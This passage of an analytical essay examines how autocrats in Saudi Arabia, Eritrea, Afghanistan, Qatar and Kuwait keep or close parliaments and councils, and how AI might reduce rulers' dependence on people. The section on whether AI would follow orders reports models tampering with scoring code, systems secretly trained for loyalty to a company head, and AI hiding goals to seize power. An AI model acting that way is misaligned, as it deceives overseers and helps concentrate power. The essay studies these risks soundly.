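| Saudi Arabia | None | A Consultative Council of 150 members whom the king appoints; no legal parties |
| Eritrea | None since independence in 1993 | One legal party; a National Assembly that has not met since 2002 |
| Afghanistan | 2018 | No parliament and no legal parties |
| Qatar | 2021 | A Shura Council of 45 members whom the emir appoints; no parties |
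| Kuwait | April 2024 | A suspended parliament; no legal parties |

**Saudi Arabia** keeps its citizens' acceptance with money from oil, which brought in about three-fifths of government revenue in 2024. For decades the royal family also played the role of the council of allies in Boix and Svolik's model. Sons of the founding king controlled separate armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry from 1963 until his death in 2011, and Abdullah, who later became king, commanded the National Guard for most of that period. A king who cheated one of these princes would have faced the prince's troops, so this was power-sharing even by Meng and colleagues' strict definition. The family could also remove a king, as it did in 1964, when senior princes replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal.

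In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia set up an Allegiance Council of princes to approve future heirs. In June 2017, 31 of its 34 members reportedly approved King Salman's decision to make his son Mohammed crown prince in place of an older cousin. That November the authorities detained dozens of princes, ministers and businessmen, including the commander of the National Guard. The crown prince has since controlled all the main armed services, directly or through relatives he trusts. The council still exists, but its members no longer have the troops that would let them refuse him. The United States is the kingdom's main foreign protector and signed a defence agreement with it in November 2025.

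**Eritrea** is a better test, because President Isaias Afwerki had neither a royal family nor much oil. He led the movement that won independence from Ethiopia, and it became the only legal party. The country ratified a constitution in 1997, but he never put it into effect. In 2001 fifteen senior party members published a letter calling on him to convene the party's central council and the National Assembly. Police arrested eleven of them that September, and the government has never tried them. The party has held no congress since 1994.

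Eritrea's army took over much of the work of the party and the assembly. The law sets national service at 18 months, but since the border war with Ethiopia the government has kept many conscripts for years, using them as soldiers, builders, teachers and clerks. Generals oversee much of the country. The government earns money from a few mines and from a 2 per cent tax on the income of Eritreans abroad. This gives the ruler labour and obedience without bargaining, but hundreds of thousands of people have left, and in January 2013 soldiers briefly occupied the information ministry and demanded that the government apply the constitution and free political prisoners.

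**Afghanistan** had an elected parliament until the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The Taliban abolished the election commission that December, closed the parliament's offices in May 2022 and banned all political parties in August 2023. Their movement does much of what a ruling party does elsewhere. It has a leadership council and a network of clerics and commanders who served through twenty years of war before they received any posts. In the summer of 2022, the government brought several thousand clerics to Kabul to show national support, and they pledged allegiance to Hibatullah Akhundzada, the supreme leader.

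Akhundzada rules from Kandahar and sometimes overrides the ministers in Kabul. In March 2022 girls' secondary schools opened for a few hours before an order from the leadership closed them. The interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, who has many fighters of his own, criticised the monopolising of power in a speech in February 2023 and kept his post. A deputy foreign minister who called for girls' schools to reopen in January 2025 soon left the country. Neither man had a formal body to defend him, so the difference suggests that a critic's own armed following protects him. No foreign protector keeps the Taliban in power, although Russia recognised their government in July 2025.

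A ruler's family can also threaten him, as happened in Qatar. In 1992, according to Gandhi and Przeworski, the emir, Sheikh Khalifa, put his sons in charge of defence, finance and petroleum, the interior, and the economy. In 1995 his son Hamad overthrew him while he was on holiday in Switzerland. This was a reshuffling coup, which Kim and Sudduth find is more common where there is no party or legislature.

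Qatar held its only national election in October 2021, when voters chose 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council. Only citizens whose families had settled in the country before 1930 could stand, and members of the Al Murrah, a large tribe, protested against the rule. Three years later the emir, Sheikh Tamim, proposed going back to appointing all the members himself, saying that the contest had divided families and tribes. About 91 per cent of voters approved the change in a referendum in November 2024. Gas income lets the state support its few hundred thousand citizens generously, and an American air base protects it from its neighbours. The emir therefore had little to gain from an election except information and prestige, and the one he held caused conflict among citizens the state already supported.

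**Kuwait** gave up much more, because its parliament had real influence. Opposition candidates won most of the seats in April 2024. The emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the new parliament on 10 May, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He and his cabinet now make laws by decree.

The emir's actions after he dissolved parliament show how it had constrained him. Three weeks later he named a crown prince, a choice that had required parliament's approval. Parliament had also helped settle a dispute in the ruling family in 2006, when it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to govern. In March 2025 the government issued a law allowing it to borrow up to 30 billion dinars (nearly 100 billion dollars), after deputies had blocked such a law for years. It has also stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, with no deputies to speak for them.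 The emir still has oil money, the ruling family and American troops, who have been in the country since they helped free it from Iraq in 1991. But oil and foreign troops supported the emir before 2024 too, so they explain how he can rule without a parliament better than why he closed it when he did.

### Whether strong rulers close institutions or empty them

In the published version of their paper, Boix and Svolik say that once a ruler's allies can no longer threaten him, his institutions either become ineffective or break down. Which outcome is more common matters a great deal, because only a breakdown is visible from outside.

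Rulers who gradually became stronger than their allies have usually left the institutions in place. Stalin kept the Politburo but made decisions elsewhere, and Mao stopped convening China's congress without abolishing it. Isaias did the same with Eritrea's assembly, and the Saudi Allegiance Council continued to exist after its members lost their independence.

Most rulers who abolished these institutions outright had just seized power. The Taliban, the juntas in the Sahel and the officers who took over Guinea in 1984 all closed bodies that their opponents had built or filled. Boix and Svolik's statistics also show that dictators who took power in a coup or civil war tended to destroy their legislatures, while communist regimes and dictators who came to power through elections tended to keep them.

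A sitting ruler has good reasons to keep a powerless institution rather than close it. Its members are mostly his own appointees, who would resent losing their salaries and titles. Closing it would also publicly show all his allies at once that he no longer meant to consult them. If he instead stops bringing important questions to it, each ally may notice at a different time, or hope that the change is temporary.

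Kuwait does not fit this pattern, since its emir closed a parliament that he and his predecessors had worked with for decades. He may have done so because he could not keep his critics out of it, as voters kept electing them. In Qatar, the election had caused trouble but the council had not, so the emir ended the election and kept the council. This suggests that a strengthened ruler will close an institution only when he cannot control who sits in it, although the evidence is a handful of cases, and institutions that survive without constraining the ruler are easy to overlook. Because rulers can keep such institutions, the share of dictatorships with a legislature, which has risen since the Cold War, is a poor measure of how many rulers still have to share power.

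Rulers may also restore an institution they have closed. Kuwait's emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and again in 1986, just after the price of oil had collapsed, so wealth alone cannot have given them the confidence to do it. In August 1990 Iraq invaded and drove the ruling family into exile. The family needed to show the world that Kuwaitis still supported it, so that October it met opposition leaders in the Saudi city of Jeddah and promised to restore the constitution. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992.

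## How far AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

Kuwait's ruling family restored parliament when it needed its citizens again. Some researchers expect AI to instead let rulers govern with the help of fewer people. Their arguments concern a hypothetical "ruler with AI", who can use AI systems in place of many of the soldiers, officials, informants and workers that rulers now depend on.

A ruler needs people to use force, run the administration, produce goods and pay taxes, and keep him informed. But soldiers can overthrow him or refuse to fire, officials can ignore instructions, workers can strike or hide their income, and informants can lie. AI might replace people in one role long before it can replace them in another, so a ruler could become safe from strikes while his generals could still overthrow him.

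### Orders that nobody can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from Svolik's point that even dictators need other people to stay in power. They argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a ruler could replace people with "singularly loyal" systems, trained to follow his instructions above all else. They focus mainly on how a small group could seize power, even in a democracy, but add that an autocrat could use the same methods to strengthen his hold on power.

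People who carry out orders can also refuse them. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead, and a third official carried out the order. Soldiers have often refused to join coups. Davidson and colleagues regard such refusals as one of the main checks on power throughout history, and a ruler who gave his orders to loyal machines would not face that check.

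A ruler could also keep replacing people with AI after securing his position, including the allies who helped him, which makes the commitment problem worse. A general who helps a ruler buy autonomous weapons is making himself unnecessary, and a promised pension won't reassure him once the weapons work. If the general sees this coming, he has reason to act against the ruler while he still commands troops. In Boix and Svolik's model, the weapons would raise λ, the ruler's own share of power.

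The argument assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's work. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have enough computers by 2030 to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, which it may not, the company could run between a million and ten billion of these systems. Each would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

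Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, because courts, legislators and the public would press for systems that obey the law. They fear AI systems could become loyal to leaders anyway, because leaders will push for obedient systems and it is hard to specify what a system should do when orders and laws conflict. A war or other emergency would also reduce scrutiny, and a dictator faces much less of it to begin with.

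Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower change that nobody has to plan. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and because governing is much easier when most people comply willingly. As governments adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states, they will need less from their citizens and have less reason to listen to them, even if elections continue.

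Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI instead of people with one funded by oil. The comparison has some support, since Boix and Svolik found that dictators whose countries depended on a few exports were slower to create legislatures. But rulers with oil money still need soldiers and officials, who can turn against them. Rulers would depend less on these people if AI could do their work.

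### People who use force

Replacing the people who use force would matter most to a ruler, because regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, and the loyalty of the security forces decided most disputes over stolen elections. He might not need to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other units from intervening. By the same reasoning, a modest force of reliable machines around the palace might be enough to stop a coup.

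No government had replaced its soldiers or riot police with machines by October 2026. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but they need pilots, technicians and people to supply them, and infantry still hold the ground. Arresting someone in a crowd is harder to automate than firing at a vehicle. Von Knebel (*Tearing at the Seams?*, 2026) thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, though they will reduce the number a government needs. The paper also cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will spread within two decades to groups outside government, which would include rebels.

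Partial automation may concentrate a ruler's dependence on fewer people instead of ending it. Suppose a ruler replaces the 5,000 men who guard his capital with armed drones that 50 technicians maintain. He can pay 50 people lavishly and watch them closely. But the 50 can meet in one room, and if half of them switch sides, the capital may have no defence. A plot among 5,000 guards would need far more people and be much easier to discover.

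### People who administer

The officials who carry out a ruler's policies also hide failures, take bribes and build followings of their own. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems would do none of this "if successfully controlled". A ruler whose local officials inflate turnout figures has a reason to want such systems.

Autocracies already use AI for office work. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen in China, introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They check documents and pass residents' complaints and requests to the right department. The district assigned each system a human guardian so that an official remains responsible for its work.

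The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has gone furthest in using AI to make laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and government services, and to use AI to track the laws' effects and suggest changes. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

The Emirati programme is weak evidence that AI can replace a ruler's allies. The Federal National Council can only advise. Half of its 40 members are appointed, and the rest are elected by voters whom the rulers select. The cabinet's lawyers already drafted the laws, so the programme mainly saves them time. The seven ruling families still have to agree on anything important, and this is the part of Emirati politics that most resembles power-sharing.

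Officials can also stop acting as a check without losing their jobs. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for policing, surveillance and military targeting in China, Russia, Israel, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and finds that the people meant to review the systems' output often failed to do so properly. A policeman who detains whomever the system flags no longer judges whether the order is right, so the ruler gains, without replacing anyone, some of the obedience that Davidson and colleagues fear.

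### People who produce and pay taxes

Von Knebel reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote. European governments passed many of their suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed mass armies and higher taxes. Industrial employers also came to depend on educated workers. He argues that elites who need neither soldiers nor workers may see elections as a burden with no benefit. They might still provide basic services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do.

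Replacing workers as a source of government income is the least advanced of the four kinds of replacement. Every government still gets most of its income from human workers, natural resources or foreign aid rather than AI. Dependence on workers might even rise before it falls. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain. Wages collapse only shortly before full automation. While wages are growing, a strike by the remaining workers could do more damage than before.

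The income from AI would also go mostly to the countries that own the models and data centres. A dictator in a poor country who replaced his clerks and factory workers with a foreign company's systems would lose their taxes and pay the company a fee, whereas a ruler with oil receives money from abroad.

### People who inform

The best evidence is about surveillance and comes mostly from China. It covers a period before today's AI systems, so it shows what rulers did with simpler tools.

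In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from people with milder complaints has to keep everyone fairly content by spending on welfare and public services. Once he can identify the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper.

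In a hypothetical county of 10,000 people, 100 are determined opponents. Public services that keep everyone else from joining a protest cost 10 yuan a person, or 100,000 yuan in total. Detaining one person costs 500 yuan. If only one detainee in ten is a real opponent, the police must detain 1,000 people to catch all 100, which costs 500,000 yuan, so the services are cheaper. If surveillance raises the share of real opponents among detainees to four in five, the police need only 125 detentions, which cost 62,500 yuan, and the ruler saves money by cutting services and making arrests instead.

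The ministry introduced the system in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. Local governments with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare and agriculture, and they arrested more political activists. Officials may have installed it first where they expected trouble, which would also produce more arrests. Xu tried to rule this out by adjusting for earlier trends and matching similar counties. He limits his theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on oil or similar income, because a ruler with plenty of money can afford both services and police.

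In Xu's study, surveillance reduced the need to win over the public but not the need for police, on whom the counties spent more. Facial recognition may have reduced the need for police too. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched reports of local unrest in China with government purchases. The data include 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police bought more facial-recognition software and better cameras in the quarter after unrest. Police agencies that had bought more of the software then hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

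Beraja and colleagues tested whether the software worked by using the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but not police budgets. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. The data could overstate the effect, because they come from news reports, and a government that watches people more closely may also suppress more news. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

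Police in several autocracies now rely on AI surveillance tools. In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data on residents and flags people it classes as suspicious. A leaked bulletin covering one week in June 2017 reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang and that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. In Moscow, police have used Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the metro, to stop activists on their way to protests.

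AI surveillance systems choose whom to investigate, but people still visit homes and run the camps. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes surveillance under Xi as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Many Chinese cities divide their neighbourhoods into small grids, each with a worker who knows the residents. A ruler with AI might need fewer secret informers, who may lie to settle private scores, but still need many people to act on what he learns.

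### Whether AI systems would follow orders

The strongest reason to doubt that a ruler could rely on AI is that developers cannot yet reliably make it do what they want. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some advanced models had tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task. A ruler who judged an AI official by turnout in its district might therefore get a false figure, much as he does from human officials.

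Davidson and colleagues write that AI systems may be easier to fool than people because by default they know much less about the situation they are in. Plotters might turn a ruler's AI guards against him by feeding them false information. Copies of an AI system also share its faults, so a flaw that makes one copy disobey a particular order may make every copy disobey at once, whereas if one human soldier in a hundred would disobey an order to fire, the other 99 still fire.

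A ruler would find it hard to check in advance whether AI systems would obey him. Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to train their systems specifically for coups, so nobody may know how the systems will respond to orders during one. They also warn that a system might hide goals of its own, help a leader take power and then take it from him. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are no better placed than democracies to hold autonomous AI to account, partly because threatening software with punishment has no effect. His argument is about legal concepts and does not show that a state would lose control, but it points to a practical problem for a dictator, who cannot bribe or frighten a machine.

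Generals are unreliable too, so a ruler might accept an imperfect AI system if it were less likely than a general to turn on him. AI may also become more reliable, since developers are working hard to make it follow instructions.

### Who controls the machines

AI systems that replace a ruler's soldiers and officials may secretly be loyal to someone else. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him. Those systems would pass this loyalty on to the later systems they helped build, until armies and ministries were using them. Davidson and colleagues think such training would be very difficult to conceal today, but expect this to become easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI. They advise governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. Many rulers have long done something similar by keeping rival armed forces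 to watch one another.

Most dictators could not build these systems themselves. Advanced AI needs chips that a handful of companies design and manufacture, mostly in the United States and Taiwan, and the American government decides who may buy the best ones. The Emirates have needed American licences for their chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can concentrate power. If democracies did this, an autocrat elsewhere would need their permission to obtain such systems. A supplier could also stop updating its software or cut off access to it, much as donors withheld aid in the 1990s.

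China is the main exception, because it has its own AI companies and the Party can discipline them. The billionaire Jack Ma disappeared from public view for months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced 48.6 per cent more software within two years of winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Other autocrats can buy surveillance tools from China, but this makes them dependent on Chinese companies and, through them, on the Chinese government.

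### Learning from people who hide what they think

Von Knebel suggests that autocracies may have an advantage in training AI, because they can gather everyone's data in one place. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that censorship makes this data poor for training. If people avoid writing about a massacre or a banned party, a system trained on their posts will learn little about either. Training it on foreign text fills the gap, but also gives it the information that the censors wanted to remove.

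Rulers who use AI still face the dictator's dilemma, in which fear hides people's opinions. Someone who hates the president can praise him online and may fool a system that reads the post, but the same person cannot easily disguise his face, his phone's location or the people he meets. Censorship should therefore weaken AI most as a guide to public opinion and least as a way of tracking known opponents.

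### Citizens without work

People who lose their jobs to AI can no longer strike, but they also have less to lose by protesting. In Tunisia, where many young graduates could not find work, protests that began in December 2010 drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali within a month. In Svolik's account, party members stay loyal because they expect well-paid posts later in their careers. If AI fills those posts, the regime loses their loyalty, but they keep their contacts and their knowledge of how it works. Dismissed soldiers can be even more dangerous. After American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, the occupation authorities disbanded Iraq's army, and many of its officers joined the insurgency.

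Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups, told the interviewer Qureshi in December 2025 that AI tools might also let the majority coordinate faster and push for its own interests. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

A ruler could support the unemployed with the profits from AI, if his country earned any. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give him power over them, because he could stop the payments. Xu's findings suggest that he might instead spend less on the public as he got better at identifying opponents. Either way, he would still need people or machines to deal with protesters. He would be in most danger if AI took over office and factory work well before it could take over policing, because he would face many unemployed citizens while still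 relying on human soldiers, some of whom would have unemployed relatives.

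## Which institutions a ruler with AI would keep

No ruler has yet replaced his soldiers, officials and workers with machines, so any account of what such a ruler would do with his parliament, party and elections is inference. It has to rely on theories about rulers who needed people, and on the few who needed unusually little from them.

The simplest prediction is that he would abolish all three. The argument for it has three premises:

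1. Rulers keep these institutions because they need other people's cooperation.
2. AI will remove that need.
3. The institutions cost the ruler something to keep.

If all three are true, a ruler with AI would drop an institution he no longer used. The closest published version of this argument is von Knebel's, about elites who need neither workers nor soldiers. That argument concerns democracies, where voters can raise taxes on the rich. Voters in a dictatorship can rarely do that, so a dictator would save less than those elites by abolishing elections.

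### Testing the premises

A ruler's need for cooperation explains how much influence a parliament has better than it explains whether one exists. Stalin kept the Politburo after he had stopped needing its members' consent. Dictators whose countries depended on a single export were slower than others to create legislatures, but at the rate Boix and Svolik found, half of them would nonetheless have one after twenty years. Other rulers inherited their parliaments from colonial powers or introduced elections to please donors, and AI would not change either fact.

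Whether a ruler with AI would still need these institutions depends on how people can hurt him. Meng and colleagues distinguish revolt from exit, which includes hiding wealth, refusing to invest and leaving the country. Automated police could defeat a revolt, but they could not make people invest. Only a ruler who had also automated production would be safe from exit, and he would then depend on whoever supplied and maintained his machines.

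A parliament burdens a ruler mainly by constraining him. Deputies' salaries are trivial for a state, but a rejected budget or a lost election is not. A ruler can remove most of this constraint by filling the chamber with his own people and making decisions elsewhere, and after that he gains little by closing it. The third premise therefore becomes weaker as the second becomes true, because a ruler who needs nobody can also ignore his parliament without consequence.

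The argument gives good reason to expect these institutions to lose their influence, but much less reason to expect a ruler to close them.

### What AI would replace

An institution can lose its purpose because AI does the job instead or because the ruler no longer needs the job done.

**Co-optation.** A ruler who can identify the organisers of a protest has less reason to buy them off, as Xu's findings on Chinese counties suggest. The ruler would still want to win over some opponents, such as a trade union leader whose members run the ports. Policy concessions would probably go first, because a ruler gives up more by changing policy than by paying salaries. Opponents who cared about policy would then have little reason to join parliament, and its remaining members would be those who wanted the money.

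**Credible promises.** AI would make it harder for allies to punish a ruler who cheated them, so a council would be less able to hold him to his word. But it might also give him another way to make credible promises. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that states might one day use AI systems to enforce deals between them permanently, although she was not sure this would be technically possible. By extension, a ruler might give his finance minister machine guards built to refuse any order to arrest the minister. That would be power-sharing in Meng and colleagues' strict sense, since the guards would make it costly to break the promise. But the minister would have to be sure that nobody could secretly retrain the machines, which is the commitment problem again, and the ruler would have to be sure that the minister could not use them to attack him.

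A ruler with an automated army might share real power through the army's control system rather than through a council. Two commanders who must both approve an order to that army can restrain the ruler more than a 500-member parliament with no control over it.

People who expect AI to fill most of a ruling party's well-paid posts will not do years of badly paid work to earn one, however secure the regime is. The party could therefore lose recruits years before AI is able to do its members' work. The ruler might not mind once AI could monitor officials and organise campaigns, but until then he would have a weaker party and no substitute for it.

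**Information.** AI can read complaints, count people in a square and detect a drop in a factory's electricity use. It does much worse when officials control its inputs. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write that local officials suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to exaggerate how well they work. A secret ballot or an outspoken deputy can bypass both the officials and the companies, so a ruler who fears his citizens would still have a use for elections and legislatures, though one who no longer feared them might not care what they thought.

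**Shows of strength.** Simpser argues that a rigged landslide impresses people because thousands of helpers must have taken part. If software did the canvassing and altered the count, the result would show only that the ruler owned the software. A parade of armed drones would probably impress his generals more. The kind of obedience Wedeen saw in Syria would survive as long as people still had to take part.

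AI cannot replace a foreign government's approval, but it could change what the ruler needs from abroad. If he depended on another country for chips and software, that country could ask for elections in return, though the elections would only need to look acceptable.

### A ruler with AI surveillance only

AI's effect on a ruler depends on which people it has replaced. In Boix and Svolik's model, λ is the ruler's share of power and r is the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. Surveillance mainly raises r, because plotters are more likely to be caught and so expect a heavier punishment, even if the sentence stays the same.

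In the earlier example, the ruler holds 0.2 of all power, needs 0.6 to govern and pays his allies generously. If he cheated, a rebellion would succeed three times out of four with r at 1, but only one time in four if surveillance raised r to 3.

A council that shows the allies the accounts is then worth less to the ruler. Its main benefit was to prevent rebellions by allies who wrongly suspected him of cheating, and most such rebellions would now fail anyway. In the example, the council used to add 2.8 to the value of holding office. With r at 3, it adds only 1.5. When r reaches about 3.6, the ruler does better by cheating his allies, with or without a council.

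This may overstate the ruler's safety, because somebody has to run the surveillance system. If the head of the security police gains power at the ruler's expense and λ falls to 0.1, the chance of a successful rebellion rises from 25 back to 40 per cent.

Anastasopoulos and Lian make the strongest case that surveillance does not free a ruler from the public. The ruler has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the system flags him. A low threshold catches many innocent people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. In their example, a system is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a threat. For every million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 real opponents, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

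They argue that no improvement in AI can solve this problem, but their arithmetic does not show this. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, half of the people flagged would be real opponents. AI could also do many of the follow-up checks that overwhelm human analysts. Their other reasons are harder to answer. People change their behaviour when they know what the system looks for, for example by leaving their phones at home, and officials misuse the system. In 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

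Iran shows how little surveillance can do alone. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but millions still joined the protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A ruler in this position needs men who will shoot, so he still has to keep his promises to their commanders. He would keep most of his institutions working, though he could offer less to opponents with few followers.

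### A ruler with automated police and soldiers

Machines that use force would raise λ. Once λ passed 0.4 in the example, no coalition could replace the ruler, so his generals could no longer make the threat of removal that made his promises to them credible. A military council would probably become a façade, as would a defence ministry whose minister commanded nobody.

The country would still depend on what people produce, which Boix and Svolik's model barely covers because it concerns who can overthrow a ruler. Meng and colleagues describe several cases in which people won influence by threatening to exit. In Britain's American colonies, white settlers would not invest in their farms without protection from exploitative governors, and others could refuse to emigrate. Giving settlers seats in the lower house of the colonial assembly made them more likely to invest and others more likely to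 emigrate. In China, courts enforce the law better in regions where foreign investors are dominant, since foreigners can more easily take their money elsewhere.

A parliament or court can raise a ruler's revenue by making his tax promises believable. Suppose people produce 100 a year if they trust him to keep taxes at 30 per cent, but only 50 if they expect him to take half. He collects 30 in the first case and 25 in the second. The institution is therefore worth 5 a year to him, and he should keep it if it costs less than that.

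The ruler could instead use his automated police to force people to work. That may be enough for a mine or a plantation, where guards can see whether someone is digging. Forced labor works badly for engineers or shopkeepers, who can do the minimum without anyone being able to prove it. It can also drive people abroad, as it has in Eritrea.

This ruler would therefore have good reason to keep institutions that reassure the people who produce his income, such as commercial courts or a chamber with seats for business owners. He would have less reason to keep competitive elections, because protesters could no longer overthrow him. But he would still depend on voters as workers, so a long strike after a stolen election could cost him more than a concession.

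### A ruler who has automated the economy too

If machines did four-fifths of the work, the people in the tax example would produce 20 when they trusted the ruler and 10 when they did not. He would collect 6 from them with their trust and 5 without it, so the institution that earned their trust would be worth only 1 a year to him and, at a cost of 2, no longer worth keeping.

A ruler with AI could hold more than 60% of all power, and in Boix and Svolik's model he would then govern without allies. Davidson and colleagues suggest he might stay in power indefinitely. Von Knebel thinks the most stable autocracies of this kind might be those that still provide basic services.

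Theories that explain institutions by what a ruler needs from people make no firm prediction about a ruler who needs nothing from them. He might close parliament because it bored him, or keep it because he liked the ceremonies or believed in his own constitution. His character would matter more than any current ruler's does.

The table gives the likely outcome for each function. "Active" means the institution still affects decisions, and "façade" means it keeps its form but no longer affects them. These are judgements from theory, and nobody has been able to test them.

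| Function | Surveillance only | Automated police and soldiers | Economy automated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-optation, through seats in parliament | Active | Active only for people whose work or money he needs | Façade |
| Credible promises, through councils and parliaments | Active, but worth less to him | Façade for generals, active for investors | Façade |
| Party careers | Active, with fewer recruits | Active, but with less influence over the armed forces | Gone, except perhaps in name |
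| Information, through votes and deputies' questions | Active | Active on economic complaints | Façade or gone |
| Shows of strength, through landslide elections | Façade, and useful to him | Façade, less useful | Façade or gone |
| Foreign audiences, through multiparty elections | Façade where foreign governments ask for it | Façade where foreign governments ask for it | Gone, unless he depends on foreign suppliers |

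### Institutions that survive on paper

Hadshar expects that elections, laws and the threat of strikes could continue to exist on paper after losing their effect. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, she describes how this might happen in the United States. AI systems run by large technology companies help parties choose candidates, all of whom the companies approve of. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy and investment. She does not expect Americans to lose the vote, and points to Russia as a country that holds elections without being democratic.

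Her story is a scenario and proves nothing by itself. It is more plausible for a dictatorship than for a democracy, since many dictators already hold elections that decide little. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* discusses research on a "protective belt" for democracies, made up of strong civil society, the rule of law and institutionalised parties. Most dictators have already weakened all of these, so less would stop a parliament from becoming a façade.

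Hadshar's scenario is about how influence disappears while the forms remain. A ruler would also have reasons of his own to preserve the forms.

Closing a parliament too early would alarm the ruler's allies while they still had troops. Suppose holding office is worth 100 a year to him, his parliament costs 1 a year, and his machines will be ready in five years. Closing it now rather than then saves him 5. But if he expects to rule for another twenty years, and closing it now raises the chance of an immediate coup by one percentage point, he loses 20 on average, so he does better to wait.

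Waiting is also risky for the ruler, because his allies and citizens can see that AI is coming. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Meng and colleagues summarise, people who can mobilise frequently will settle for temporary concessions because they can demand more later, while people who rarely get the chance have reason to insist on permanent rights when they do. If AI is about to make revolt impossible, people have reason to insist on those rights while they can still revolt. The ruler might then have to share more power than before, and a cautious opposition would demand some control over the AI systems as well as seats in parliament.

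Even a secure ruler has a use for institutions in managing his succession, because he will eventually die or become too ill to govern. If he names an heir, everyone knows whom to follow next, but the heir also becomes a threat to him, a problem known as the crown prince effect. The heir may try to seize power first, fearing that the ruler will change his mind. A ruler who gave his son the codes to an automated army would face an extreme form of this problem. He could instead leave the codes with a council that would release them only after his death, though its members could conspire to release them early. AI might make a council unnecessary if the machines could be trusted to carry out his will.

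A powerless parliament can help a ruler with AI win foreign recognition, which matters as long as he trades or borrows abroad. It also gives him someone to send to international meetings and a body to ratify treaties. These benefits are small, but the parliament costs little to keep.

### The danger of a date and a meeting place

Knutsen and colleagues found that regimes are far more likely to break down in election years than in others. This is the best reason for a ruler to abolish elections, but it is strongest for a ruler who has AI only for surveillance, since that ruler still depends on soldiers and has the most to lose from provoking them. Once machines have replaced the soldiers, a crowd on election night is less of a threat, and the ruler can hold the vote more safely. AI may therefore weaken the reasons to abolish elections about as fast as the reasons to keep them.

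Parliament is less dangerous to a ruler as a meeting place than it used to be. A ruler can monitor a few hundred deputies in one building more easily than a few hundred organisers scattered across the country, and better surveillance increases this advantage.

These institutions would be much more dangerous to a ruler if his AI systems followed the law instead of him, as Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and companies design them to do. In a country whose automated army obeyed the constitution, a lost election or a vote to remove the ruler would take effect without any general having to choose a side. Parliament would then have more power than most dictators' parliaments have ever had. The ruler could have the systems retrained to obey him personally, which is one of Hadshar's main fears. Or he could keep a compliant parliament to change the law whenever he wanted the systems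 to do something illegal. He would then depend on a parliament that seemed powerless, and a few deputies who refused to vote for a change could cause him serious trouble.

### Signs that an institution still has influence

A ruler may keep a parliament for any of these reasons, so its survival is weak evidence that it limits the ruler's power. Events the ruler would have preferred to avoid are better evidence.

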